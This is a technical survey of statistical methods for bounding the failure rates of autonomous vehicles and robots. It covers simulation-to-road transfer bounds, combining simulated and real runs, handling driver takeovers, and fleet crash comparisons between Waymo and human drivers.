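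*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial planner for a self-driving truck by adding errors to the perceived position of a vehicle cutting in ahead. Plain sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing, which trains an adversary to choose the errors, caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. A diffusion model trained to generate dangerous errors caused collisions in about 3% of runs.

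Neither percentage is a failure probability, because the researchers did not weight the collisions. They wanted to find and diagnose failures, and the adversary tended to repeat a single pattern. The 2,000 clean runs support an upper limit of 0.15% on the failure probability, but only for the assumed distribution of errors. Successive errors are independent under that distribution, so using it to weight the collisions could badly understate the risk from errors that persist.

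### Compositional statistical model checking

Pomalapally and colleagues estimate a policy's performance on a long route from separate simulations of the route's parts, and they save runs by reusing these simulations. In their October 2026 experiments, they ran 1,000 simulations each for a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve. They use importance sampling to join the parts, not to make failures more common.

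The method expresses each requirement as a small state machine that tracks the relevant history of the drive. For the rule against driving slowly for more than three consecutive time steps, it tracks the current number of consecutive slow steps. If a car leaves the straight road with a count of two, the program rescores the recorded intersection runs with the count starting at two, without running new simulations.

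The program then corrects for how cars enter each part. If cars leave the straight road faster than they started in the separate intersection runs, the runs with a fast start need more weight. The correct weight is the density of a starting state among cars leaving the straight road, divided by its density among the intersection runs. These densities are unknown, so the researchers use kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every observed state and adds the curves. The estimate becomes accurate as the number of observations grows, but the method does not limit the error for 1,000 runs. It also works poorly with many variables, so the researchers intend it for descriptions such as speed and heading, not for images.

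The experiments tested MetaDrive's built-in neural expert policy on seven routes and four requirements, giving 28 pairs, and compared each prediction with 1,000 direct runs of the whole route. The average difference was 3.9 percentage points. If both results had only the chance error of 1,000 independent runs, the average would be below 2 points. The largest difference, 11.6 points, was for whether the car would at some point steer sharply for three consecutive steps. On a route with its parts in random order, this happened in 31.0% of direct runs, but the method predicted 42.6%.

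The errors often made the policy look better than it was. On the five routes with a fixed order, the method overestimated compliance with the two safety requirements in nine of ten cases, by up to 7.8 points. It was also unreliable for the rarest outcomes in the study:

| Outcome | Route | Direct runs | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-slow-fast speed pattern | Straight, then one random part | 1.3% | 4.2% |
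| Too many consecutive slow steps | Straight, then one random part | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| More than one near-stop | Straight, then one random part | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| No sustained sharp steering | Straight, roundabout, curve | 3.7% | 0.4% |

The method saves time when there are many routes to test. Given 15 minutes for each prediction, it collected 14.6 times as many runs on average as direct simulation, because its runs were shorter and it could simulate the parts in parallel. Its predictions then deviated from its own earlier results by an average of 2.9 points, compared with 3.9 for direct simulation. These deviations measure how quickly each method's results settle, not whether they are correct. When both methods had the same total computing time, the method's average deviation was 3.8 points, almost the same as direct simulation's 3.9.

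The four requirements cover only speed and steering, not collisions, and most of the violations were common. For a collision limit of 1 in 1,000, an average error of 3.9 percentage points would be 39 times the limit. A thousand runs of the straight road would also contain, on average, only one example of an exit state that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring. If that state leads to a crash at the next intersection, both its estimated density and the predicted crash rate depend almost entirely on that one observation.

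## When does a bound from simulation hold on the road?

A bound on a policy's failure probability in simulation holds on the road only if there is a limit on how much the distribution of runs can differ between the two. The limit can be on the difference between probabilities or on their ratio, and the choice matters a great deal for rare failures.

### Two transfer bounds

Let S be the distribution of runs in the simulator, R the road distribution, and F the set of all runs that end in failure. The failure probability is then p_sim = S(F) in simulation and p_road = R(F) on the road. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that S and R give to any one event. Failure is one such event, so

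p_road ≤ p_sim + d.

The other bound uses the density ratio R(x)/S(x), which is how many times likelier run x is on the road than in the simulator. If this ratio never exceeds M, then

p_road = Σ S(x) × [R(x)/S(x)] ≤ M × p_sim,

where the sum covers the failed runs.

To enforce the limit of 1 in 1,000 with d = 0.0002, the assessor must show that p_sim is below 0.0008, which takes 3,744 simulated runs without a failure instead of 2,995. With M = 2, p_sim must be below 0.0005, which takes 5,990. If the assessor ignores the mismatch and the simulator halves the failure rate, a policy that fails once in 1,000 runs on the road has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 simulated runs without a failure, instead of 5%.

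The additive bound can never fall below d. If p_sim is 1 in 100 million and d is 0.01, the additive bound is still about 1%, whereas the multiplicative bound with M = 10 is 1 in 10 million. Even with M as small as 2, d can be as high as 0.5. But M is infinite if a failure can occur on the road and is impossible in the simulator. If the ratio is at most M except in a set of runs with total road probability e, the mixed bound p_road ≤ M × p_sim + e still holds.

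For camera-driven policies, the distance between complete runs is close to 1, because rendered images nearly always differ detectably from real ones. The assessor can instead use the difference in failure probability alone. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, do this by assuming that p_road exceeds p_sim by at most a chosen allowance and adding that allowance to the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit. In their test with a simulated four-legged robot, the limit kept its confidence level whenever the true difference was within the allowance. They tried allowances up to 0.15 and concede that choosing one may be hard.

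Success rates in simulation and reality can differ widely. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested learned policies for a robot arm in matched simulated and real episodes. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 of the 67 pairs with different outcomes, the policy succeeded in simulation and failed in reality. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated episodes but in only three of nine real ones. The paper attributes the low real scores on bin tasks largely to the weight of the real bin, which was so much lighter than the simulated one that the arm easily pushed it away. It recommends treating simulated success rates as upper bounds on real ones. This fits its results, but the bound is not guaranteed to hold for another robot or a car.

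### How small errors add up over a run

Suppose that, given any history, the distributions of the next time step in the simulator and on the road differ by at most 0.0001 in total variation distance. If the random choices in a simulated run and a real run are matched as closely as possible, the two runs diverge at each step with probability at most 0.0001. A 60-second run at ten steps per second has 600 steps, so the runs stay identical throughout with probability at least 0.9999^600 ≈ 0.942. The total variation distance between the distributions of complete runs is therefore at most about 0.058, which is 58 times the permitted failure rate.

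The true difference can be that large. If every step on the road carries a 0.0001 chance of a fatal hazard that the simulator lacks, a policy that never fails in simulation will fail in 5.8% of real runs. Without further assumptions, keeping the total below 0.0005 requires a mismatch per step below about 8 in 10 million.

If each step can be up to 1.001 times as likely on the road as in simulation, these ratios multiply, and M, the largest ratio for a whole trajectory, can reach 1.8 after 600 steps. With a ratio of up to 1.01 per step, M can reach about 390.

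Many per-step differences are harmless, such as a car standing a millimetre further left. The Wasserstein distance accounts for this by measuring how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *SPiDR* (2025) bounds this distance between simulated and real motion with high probability, but the bound includes a model mismatch that more data cannot remove. Turning such a distance into a safety bound requires a continuity assumption. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), for example, assumes that the expected safety cost changes by at most a constant times the distance between two environments' parameters. That constant may be very large for a camera network, which can detect a pedestrian in one image and miss them in a slightly darker one.

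### The cost of measuring the mismatch

An assessor could try to measure the mismatch by repeating simulated runs in reality. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) takes the largest difference between simulated and real behaviour in N random trials. With confidence 1 − (1 − e)^N, the difference in a new trial exceeds this maximum with probability at most e.

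This is the same zero-failure formula, but the event is a simulator error larger than any seen before, instead of a crash. Showing with 95% confidence that such an error has a probability below 1 in a million takes about 3 million real trials. One million trials give only 63% confidence.

Even for the example's limit, measuring the mismatch takes more real runs than testing the policy directly. If the assessor reserves half of the permitted 0.001 for the mismatch, excluding a larger one takes 5,990 real runs, or 7,376 if the measurement may use only half of the 5% error. Without a simulator, 2,995 clean real runs would establish the limit. Measuring the mismatch could still save real runs if the result also applied to later versions of the policy, but someone would have to justify reusing it, because a new version may drive into situations where the simulator is less accurate.

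*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) proves a high-probability bound on the gap between a mathematical model and a simulator, but not on the gap between the simulator and the road. The first gap is quick to measure because simulators can produce samples in parallel.

### What could justify a value of M

A limit on the density ratio has to come from knowledge about the causes of failure. Suppose heavy rain occurs in 2% of simulated runs and at most 5% of real ones, and that simulated and real runs have the same distribution within each kind of weather. A rainy run is then at most 2.5 times as likely on the road as in the simulator, so M is 2.5 and the assessor needs 7,488 clean runs. If the assessor raises the share of rain in the simulator to 5%, M falls to about 1.05, because dry runs may still be slightly more common on the road than in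 the simulator, and the assessor needs only 3,152 clean runs.

A simulator for safety assessment should therefore produce known hazards at least as often as they might occur on the road. This requires only an upper limit on each hazard's frequency, and for some hazards the assessor can get that limit from ordinary driving records, without testing the policy. He et al. call conditions such as weather "naturalistic variables" because their distribution hardly depends on the vehicle. They distinguish these from "adversarial variables", such as the behaviour of people who react to the vehicle, for which records of other cars are a poor guide.

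The ratios for several independent conditions multiply, so three conditions that may each be twice as common on the road give M = 8. The calculation also does not account for how realistic the simulated rain is. If real spray hides a cyclist and simulated spray does not, some failures on the road have no counterpart in the simulator, and no value of M is large enough to cover them.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

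Instead of assuming a limit on the mismatch, the assessor can use real runs to correct the simulator's average error. The data consist of n pairs, each a real run and a simulation of the same scene, and k further simulated runs. With F for the real result, G for the simulated result and b for a constant, the estimate is

p̂ = b × (mean of G over the k further runs) + (mean of F − b × G over the n pairs).

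Suppose 10 of 200 real runs fail, 6 of their simulated counterparts fail, and 400 of 10,000 further simulated runs fail. With b = 1, the estimate is 4% + (5% − 3%) = 6%.

The simulator's bias appears once with each sign, so it cancels, provided that the pairs and the further scenes are random samples from the road distribution. With b = 1, the method is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which treats simulated results as predictions of real ones. The control variates method chooses b to minimise the variance. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the variance is then 1 − rho² × k/(k + n) times that of the real runs alone, where rho here is the correlation between real and simulated results. The variance therefore falls by at most 81% when the correlation is 0.9, and by at most 25% when it is 0.5.

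*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects. The table compares its results with those of Luo and colleagues.

| Study | Real measurement | Correlation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Distance to the nearest vehicle in 138 drives through intersections | 0.995 | 83% less variance |
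| Luo and colleagues | Velocity error of a four-legged robot in 200 runs | 0.07 | 0.3% less variance |
| Badithela and colleagues | Picking score of a policy trained on one task, 60 trials | 0.72 | Over 25% of real trials |
| Badithela and colleagues | Picking score of a general policy, four starting positions, 60 trials | 0.59 | Over 20% of real trials |
| Badithela and colleagues | The same policy, three starting positions, 60 trials | −0.05 | None |

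In the first row, reaching the same precision with real driving alone would have taken 807 drives. For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the training used up 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance fell by only about 6%.

The two methods' intervals are not equally reliable. Badithela and colleagues use intervals that are valid for any number of trials. They warn that the control-variate intervals use a variance estimated from few pairs, and in their experiments the coverage of those intervals seemed to worsen as they added simulations.

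When pairs are not available, *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the result from a description of the scene, using data from simulators, other regions or earlier policies. Only scenes from the target distribution enter the final estimate, so errors in the network do not bias it. The method reduced the variance by 15% to 20% when a driving policy moved from the United States to Germany, and by 38.4% when a new policy version followed five older ones. Both driving experiments used simulated or recorded results instead of new road tests, and the intervals are approximate.

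Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, need neither pairs nor an accurate simulator. They test each candidate value of the mean with a martingale, as a confidence sequence does, and use a collection of simulators only to decide how much to bet on the next real result. Poor simulators lead to poor bets, but Ville's inequality still limits the probability of error. Their intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of the comparison methods, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real results. With a deliberately biased collection of simulators, the average reduction was 22.9%, though it varied widely. In two of the robot studies, the simulators were artificial distributions that did not model the robot.

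None of these methods lets the assessor certify the limit of 1 in 1,000 with fewer real runs. A real failure either has a simulated counterpart that also fails or it does not, so

p_road ≤ p_sim + P(the real run fails and the simulated one does not).

Only real runs can bound the last term, and bringing the bound below 0.001 takes at least 2,995 of them. Chen and Weng's method has the same minimum, however good the simulators are. The largest possible bet against the candidate value 0.001 multiplies the evidence by 1/0.999 after each clean real run, so reaching the required factor of 20 takes 2,995 runs.

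The savings in these studies apply to averages that a few dozen or a few hundred trials can measure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, recommends about 100 real trials for reporting a success rate, which gives a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. That margin is small enough to compare robots that often fail, but it is 100 times the 0.1% failure rate the assessor wants to enforce. At a 0.1% failure rate, 200 pairs would have an 82% chance of containing no real failure, in which case the assessor could not estimate the correlation.

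### Worst cases and conformal methods

When no single road distribution is credible, the assessor can define a set of them and calculate the highest failure probability over the set. This is called distributionally robust analysis. The result depends heavily on how the assessor defines the set, as the following calculation for p_sim = 0.0001 shows. Relative entropy is the average logarithm of the density ratio over real runs.

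| Assumed limit on the mismatch | Highest possible p_road |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
| Total variation distance of 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| Relative entropy of 0.01 | about 0.0038 |
| Density ratio of 2 | 0.0002 |
| Density ratio of 10 | 0.001 |

The guarantee holds only if the real distribution lies in the set, and simulated runs cannot confirm that it does. One way to test such an assumption is the validation step of Peper et al., which checks perception errors from a new environment against a model's intervals. For people who react to the vehicle, He et al. suggest assuming the worst behaviour that laws and expert knowledge allow.

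Conformal prediction bounds the probability that the next run will be more extreme than every earlier one. The assessor records a score for each of n calibration runs, such as the largest error in the estimated distance to an obstacle, and uses the highest as a threshold. If the next run is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that every order of the n + 1 runs is equally likely, its score exceeds the threshold with probability at most 1/(n + 1). A bound of 1 in 1,000 requires 999 runs. This is fewer than 2,995 because the bound is an average over calibration samples, and a particular sample may give a threshold that is too low.

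Runs from a simulator are not exchangeable with runs on the road. There are several ways to adapt the method, and each replaces exchangeability with another requirement:

- If the total variation distance is at most d, the assessor can add d to the error probability. With d = 0.0005, the limit takes 1,999 runs, and with d = 0.001 or more no number is enough. Vincent and colleagues make the same kind of correction when they bound a high percentile of a robot's cost.
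- Weighted conformal prediction counts each calibration run in proportion to its density ratio. The ratio has to be known, which is unrealistic for camera images.
- Adaptive conformal prediction raises or lowers the threshold after each result. It needs no assumption about the shift, but it requires the true result of every run and controls only the long-run share of errors. For crashes, it would have to learn from the accidents it is meant to prevent.

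### A statistically verified policy on real hardware

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), Curcio, Cao and Caccamo tested how policies with a statistical guarantee behave outside the simulator. They trained neural controllers for two systems, a cart that balances a pole and a quadrotor drone. Their program trains a controller for a small region of starting states and verifies it by statistical model checking. If any runs fail, the program adds them to the training set and repeats both steps. Once the controller passes, the program enlarges the region.

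Each certificate gives 99% confidence that at most 1% of runs violate a safety constraint or miss a performance target. By the zero-failure formula, 459 runs without a failure are enough. The final regions were 6.14 times as large as those from a mathematical proof for the cart and 224.04 times as large for the drone. If these factors refer to volume, as the paper's objective suggests, both regions grew by an average of about 57% along each state variable, of which the cart has 4 and the drone has 12. Four controllers trained by standard reinforcement learning violated the constraints in 7% to 20% of runs in the enlarged cart region and 15% to 54% in the enlarged drone region.

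The verified controllers also worked on real hardware. The version trained with noise brought the cart to rest in 1.2 to 1.7 seconds from three starting distances, with or without a large fan blowing at it. The mathematically certified controller usually took more than 18 seconds. With the fan on, that controller failed to fly the drone, while both neural controllers completed the course.

These results are encouraging, but they do not extend the 1% bound to the hardware. The certificate covers the simulator's disturbances and starting states drawn uniformly from the region, and a handful of successful real runs are weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, let alone 0.1%. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so the test did not involve a camera network. The program would also have to divide the permitted 1% error among its verification attempts, as an assessor does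 for successive versions of a policy.

The early controllers had passed verification for the initial, smaller regions, but neither of the early drone controllers completed the course in a second, more detailed simulator. Flying the course may have taken them outside their verified region. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer. The evidence supports region size as an indicator of robustness, but it comes from two systems and does not show how large the region must be.

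### Neural simulators and reconstructed scenes

Neural simulators reduce the visual mismatch by rendering scenes from recordings or by predicting the next camera images with a world model, a network trained on video. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot systems, when a policy is evaluated in a world model, the model may predict the wrong consequence of an action, and the program that judges the result may accept a failure or reject a success.

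Developers publish several kinds of validation. Image-similarity scores compare generated frames with real ones, either pixel by pixel or through averages of image features. These scores don't bound d or M, because two sets of images can have the same average features and still differ in whether a distant pedestrian is visible. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compares predicted videos over long sequences, in which earlier models let the robot's position drift or lost fine details. This drift is per-step error accumulating over a run.

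Other validations compare policies. *Physical AI* describes a study of a world model based on Google's video generator Veo. The study used more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions, on five tasks for two-armed robots, to test whether the model ranks the versions correctly and detects safety violations. As with NVIDIA's ranking tests of OmniDreams, a correct ranking gives neither d nor M.

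Paired outcomes come closest to what the assessor needs, since they estimate the difference between p_road and p_sim directly. For example, in *Sim2Val*, Luo and colleagues reconstructed real intersection drives with a neural simulator and ran the same driving policy on the road and in simulation. The correlations between the two exceeded 0.9 for distance to other vehicles and for lane position, but neither measurement is a crash rate. Because the policy was the same, the simulated car probably stayed close to the recorded path, where the reconstruction has the most data. A new policy that swerves would see images from viewpoints no camera recorded, and crashes are most likely in those situations.

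Reconstructing scenes from a random sample of real drives solves part of the problem, because the starting situations then follow the road distribution and only the rendering and the reactions of other road users can differ. The uncertainty from the finite number of scenes remains. If a world model also generates the starting situations, the bound requires evidence that they follow the road distribution.

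### What vehicle rules require

Regulators accept simulation as evidence if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of automated driving systems, requires a credibility assessment for any virtual tests a manufacturer submits. The assessment covers what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the intended driving conditions. Guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe use the same five criteria.

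Manufacturers have to compare simulated results with physical tests, which can include comparing detection rates, vehicle positions or the moment of braking. They also have to justify the accuracy they consider sufficient, describe the remaining uncertainty and document where the simulator is valid. The comparison can expose errors like the wrong mass for the robot's bin.

The rules do not require a limit on the total variation distance or the density ratio, so a simulator's approval does not give the assessor a value to use in either bound. Even if a braking model matches all 50 track tests to within a few centimetres, the mismatch rate in such tests could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. For a claim about 1 in 1,000 runs, the assessor still has to argue from engineering knowledge that the rare situations missing from those tests are no more dangerous on the road than in the simulator.

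## What can be concluded from recorded road driving alone?

An assessor who has only a fleet's record of past drives on public roads can estimate how often the fleet crashed on those roads. The largest driverless fleet has driven enough miles to show that it is involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Its record is still too short to support a similar claim about deaths, and it is weak evidence about a new software release or a new city.

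### A fixed set of runs

In *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*, Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004) use "black box" to mean a system already in use that the tester can observe but cannot start in a chosen state or run again on request. This is stricter than the sense in which only the system's internals are hidden, and it rules out sequential testing. Their algorithm reports a p-value with each verdict and sometimes returns "don't know".

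Younes (2005), in *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems*, agreed that nobody can fix the error probabilities in advance for such a system, but criticised how Sen and colleagues interpreted their results. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the rejected hypothesis were true. In Younes's example, a system must change state within 100 time units with probability at least 0.9, and 63 of 100 recorded runs do so. If the true probability were 0.9, the chance of 63 or fewer successes would be about 1 in 1.8 trillion, so Younes concludes that the system violates the requirement. The true probability in the example is 0.63, so the conclusion is correct.

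Younes's rule always accepts the hypothesis with the lower p-value, so it is wrong almost half the time when the true probability is close to the threshold. The p-value therefore does not limit how often the method errs. With 5 successes in 501 runs and a threshold of 0.01, Younes's rule accepts the requirement with a p-value of 0.562, while the rule of Sen and colleagues rejects it with a p-value of 0.614, and there is little evidence for either verdict.

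A safety assessor can restore the false-pass limit by deciding, before seeing the record, to pass the policy only if the p-value is at most 5%. This is the fixed-size binomial test again, and it is valid if nobody ended the record at a favourable moment. But the assessor no longer controls whether the record is long enough, and with fewer than 2,995 runs even a policy that never fails cannot pass.

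Younes also objects that Sen and colleagues treat every part of a recorded run that begins in a given state as a fresh run from that state. Doing so is valid only if what happens next depends on the current state alone, which is not the case when the policy remembers earlier camera frames.

### Drives that end in a takeover

A recording may stop before the outcome is clear. Younes repeats the example with recordings that all end at time 50. On average, 39 of 100 systems have changed state by then, and the other 61 runs are undecided. An analyst who drops the undecided runs has 39 successes out of 39 and concludes, with a p-value of 0.016, that the system meets the requirement when it does not. If the analyst allows for every possible outcome of the 61 runs, the p-value for that conclusion could be anywhere between 0.00003 and almost 1, so the recordings do not show whether the system meets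 the requirement.

Road tests with a safety driver have the same problem, because a takeover ends the policy's run before anyone can see whether it would have crashed. Suppose that of 3,010 supervised runs, 3,000 end safely and 10 end in a takeover. Dropping the takeovers gives an upper limit on the failure probability just below 0.001, and the policy passes. Counting them all as failures gives an upper limit of 0.0056. If even one of the ten would have ended in a crash, the record is too short for the policy to pass, because one failure raises the requirement to 4,742 runs. Takeovers are also more misleading than recordings that stop at a fixed time, because drivers tend to intervene when the danger is greatest.

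Developers can replay each takeover in simulation to estimate what the car would have done, but the simulation may not match the road. Counting every takeover as a failure is conservative, though it penalises a policy when a nervous driver takes over unnecessarily.

The takeover rate is a poor substitute for the failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that drivers intervene in harmless situations and overlook dangerous ones that happen to end well. As the policy improves, drivers may also trust it more and pay less attention, which can itself reduce the number of takeovers. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in takeovers useful for planning tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe. Even if most updates improve the policy, the latest may have made it worse, and a forecast based on earlier versions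 would not reveal this until failures occurred.

### From runs to miles

Road records usually give miles instead of runs. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the number of failures in m miles has a Poisson distribution, and the probability of none is e^(−λ × m). Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit:

λ = 3.00/m

This is the rule of three applied to miles instead of runs. The numerator rises from 3 with no failures to 4.74 after one, 6.30 after two and 7.75 after three.

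At 25 miles per hour, the 2,995 clean runs in the running example cover only about 1,250 miles. Deaths are so rare that testing for them takes far more driving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

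If a car's death rate equals that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. If its true rate is 20% lower, showing that it is safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the second figure and similar ones from car companies because they rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small counts. The approximation has little effect on the 5 billion figure because about 43 deaths would be expected over that distance, and the exact Poisson calculation gives 5.1 billion. After a single death, however, the approximation would put the 95% upper bound on the expected number of deaths at 2.64 instead of 4.74.

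Injuries are common enough to measure. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be sufficient.

### What driverless fleets have recorded

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it does not show how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo does not list fatal crashes separately and states that its mileage is too low for a statistically significant comparison. The national death rate would also be the wrong benchmark, because it includes motorways and rural roads.

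The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. It uses exact Poisson intervals for crash rates and Clopper-Pearson intervals for the percentage reductions. The counts in the table are calculated from the company's published percentages, and the table's intervals are calculated with the Poisson method, assuming the human crash rate is known.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
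|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals do not cover errors in the benchmark. Many crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%, which is still large. Waymo stated in September 2026 that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries, but 841 is the central estimate of crashes avoided. Poisson uncertainty alone gives an interval of about 810 to 870.

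An outside analysis supports the main finding. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers over the same distance (Poisson interval 59% to 75%). For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

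This check is only partly independent because the mileage came from Waymo and the crash reports came from the companies themselves. IIHS could not calculate rates for other operators because they do not publish their driverless mileage. The federal reporting rule changed in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025, release notes). According to IIHS, companies previously had to report even minor scrapes, so comparing all reported crashes before and after the change would be misleading. The change should affect the injury and airbag counts less.

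### Software, routes and shared causes

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, so its crash rate is an average over policies, some of which are no longer in use. Its total mileage grew by 50.7 million in the three months between the March and June figures, or about 3.9 million miles a week. A release that has been in use for two weeks has driven about 8 million miles. If it were as dangerous as the average human driver, it would still have about a 19% chance of no crash with a serious injury in that time. The danger would be detectable much sooner from less severe injuries, with about 29 crashes expected instead of the usual five.

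Waymo decides whether to approve each new release using separate tests and a safety case, and uses the road record only later, to check that process. An assessor can count miles driven by earlier releases towards a new one only if there is reason to believe that the new one is no worse. Otherwise, the new release needs a fresh test, as it does in simulation.

The operator also decides where and when the cars drive. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in the Phoenix benchmark and 6.71 in the San Francisco benchmark, so the expected number of crashes depends heavily on the mix of cities. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the areas where its cars drive, but lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. Its comparison leaves out motorways and covers only cities with no appreciable snowfall. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caveat that the cars also use only urban roads mapped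 in advance. In July 2026 Waymo said it would soon begin driverless operation in Denver, where snow is common, but no number of additional miles in Phoenix would show how the cars handle snow.

A fleet's crashes may share a cause because every car runs similar software. If crashes came in groups of three, each group caused by one fault, the Poisson intervals would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. The reduction in injury crashes would then be roughly 78% to 87%, so the comparison with human drivers would still hold. Even if the three serious crashes counted as a single event, the reduction in serious crashes would be at least 71%. A claim based on a record without deaths is more sensitive to shared causes. If each fault caused three deaths, the distance required to support it would triple from 275 million to about 825 million miles.

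### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses nothing the assessor knew before the driving began. Bayesian inference can use that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution. When the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of that distribution that nobody can justify.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of the prior distribution. Zhao and colleagues use a goal g for the failure rate, the assessor's confidence θ that the car has reached it, and a lowest rate that any car could achieve. Many prior distributions fit this description. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence that the failure rate is below a limit L, and reports that confidence.

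If the record contains no failures, the worst case has a simple form. A car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses it has a failure rate only just above L, where it is hardest to detect. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is below L is

θ × (1 − g)^n / [θ × (1 − g)^n + (1 − θ) × (1 − L)^n].

For 95% confidence, this gives approximately

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (L − g).

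Suppose L is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the developer aims for a rate 100 times lower. An assessor with 90% prior confidence that the car has reached this goal needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of the classical 275 million. An assessor with 10% prior confidence needs 476 million. The method matches the classical figure at a prior confidence of about 50%. In the running example, 90% prior confidence that the policy fails in at most 1 in 10,000 runs would reduce the requirement from 2,995 clean runs to 830.

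The dispute is mainly about how to justify the prior confidence of 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem that stops the car without machine learning could justify it, because engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional means. They add that simulation and the record of similar systems can contribute. A sceptic can reply that the road test then only raises the confidence from 90% to 95%, and that the rest depends on evidence that may be much weaker for a camera-driven policy. If only half of all such cars meet the goal and the others are just above the limit, 69 million clean miles justify a confidence of 68%. Zhao and colleagues concede that how to support sufficiently strong prior beliefs is still an open question. However, the usual alternatives also contain a prior, and a uniform distribution chosen for convenience is harder to defend than a single stated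 belief.

By the same theorem, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, well above the classical 435 million. In the new worst case, a car that meets the goal has the lowest possible death rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at 1 in 10^15 miles. A death is almost impossible at that rate, so even one is overwhelming evidence that the car missed its goal. Zhao and colleagues defend this caution as serving public safety, but the result depends on a minimum rate that the assessor can hardly measure.

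The method also extends to a new city or software version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from the start, because the assessor began with a 90% belief that the old version had met the goal but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

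These figures all assume that failures in different miles are independent. Zhao and colleagues leave correlated failures to future work, so adding a prior belief does not solve the problem of a fault shared by the whole fleet.
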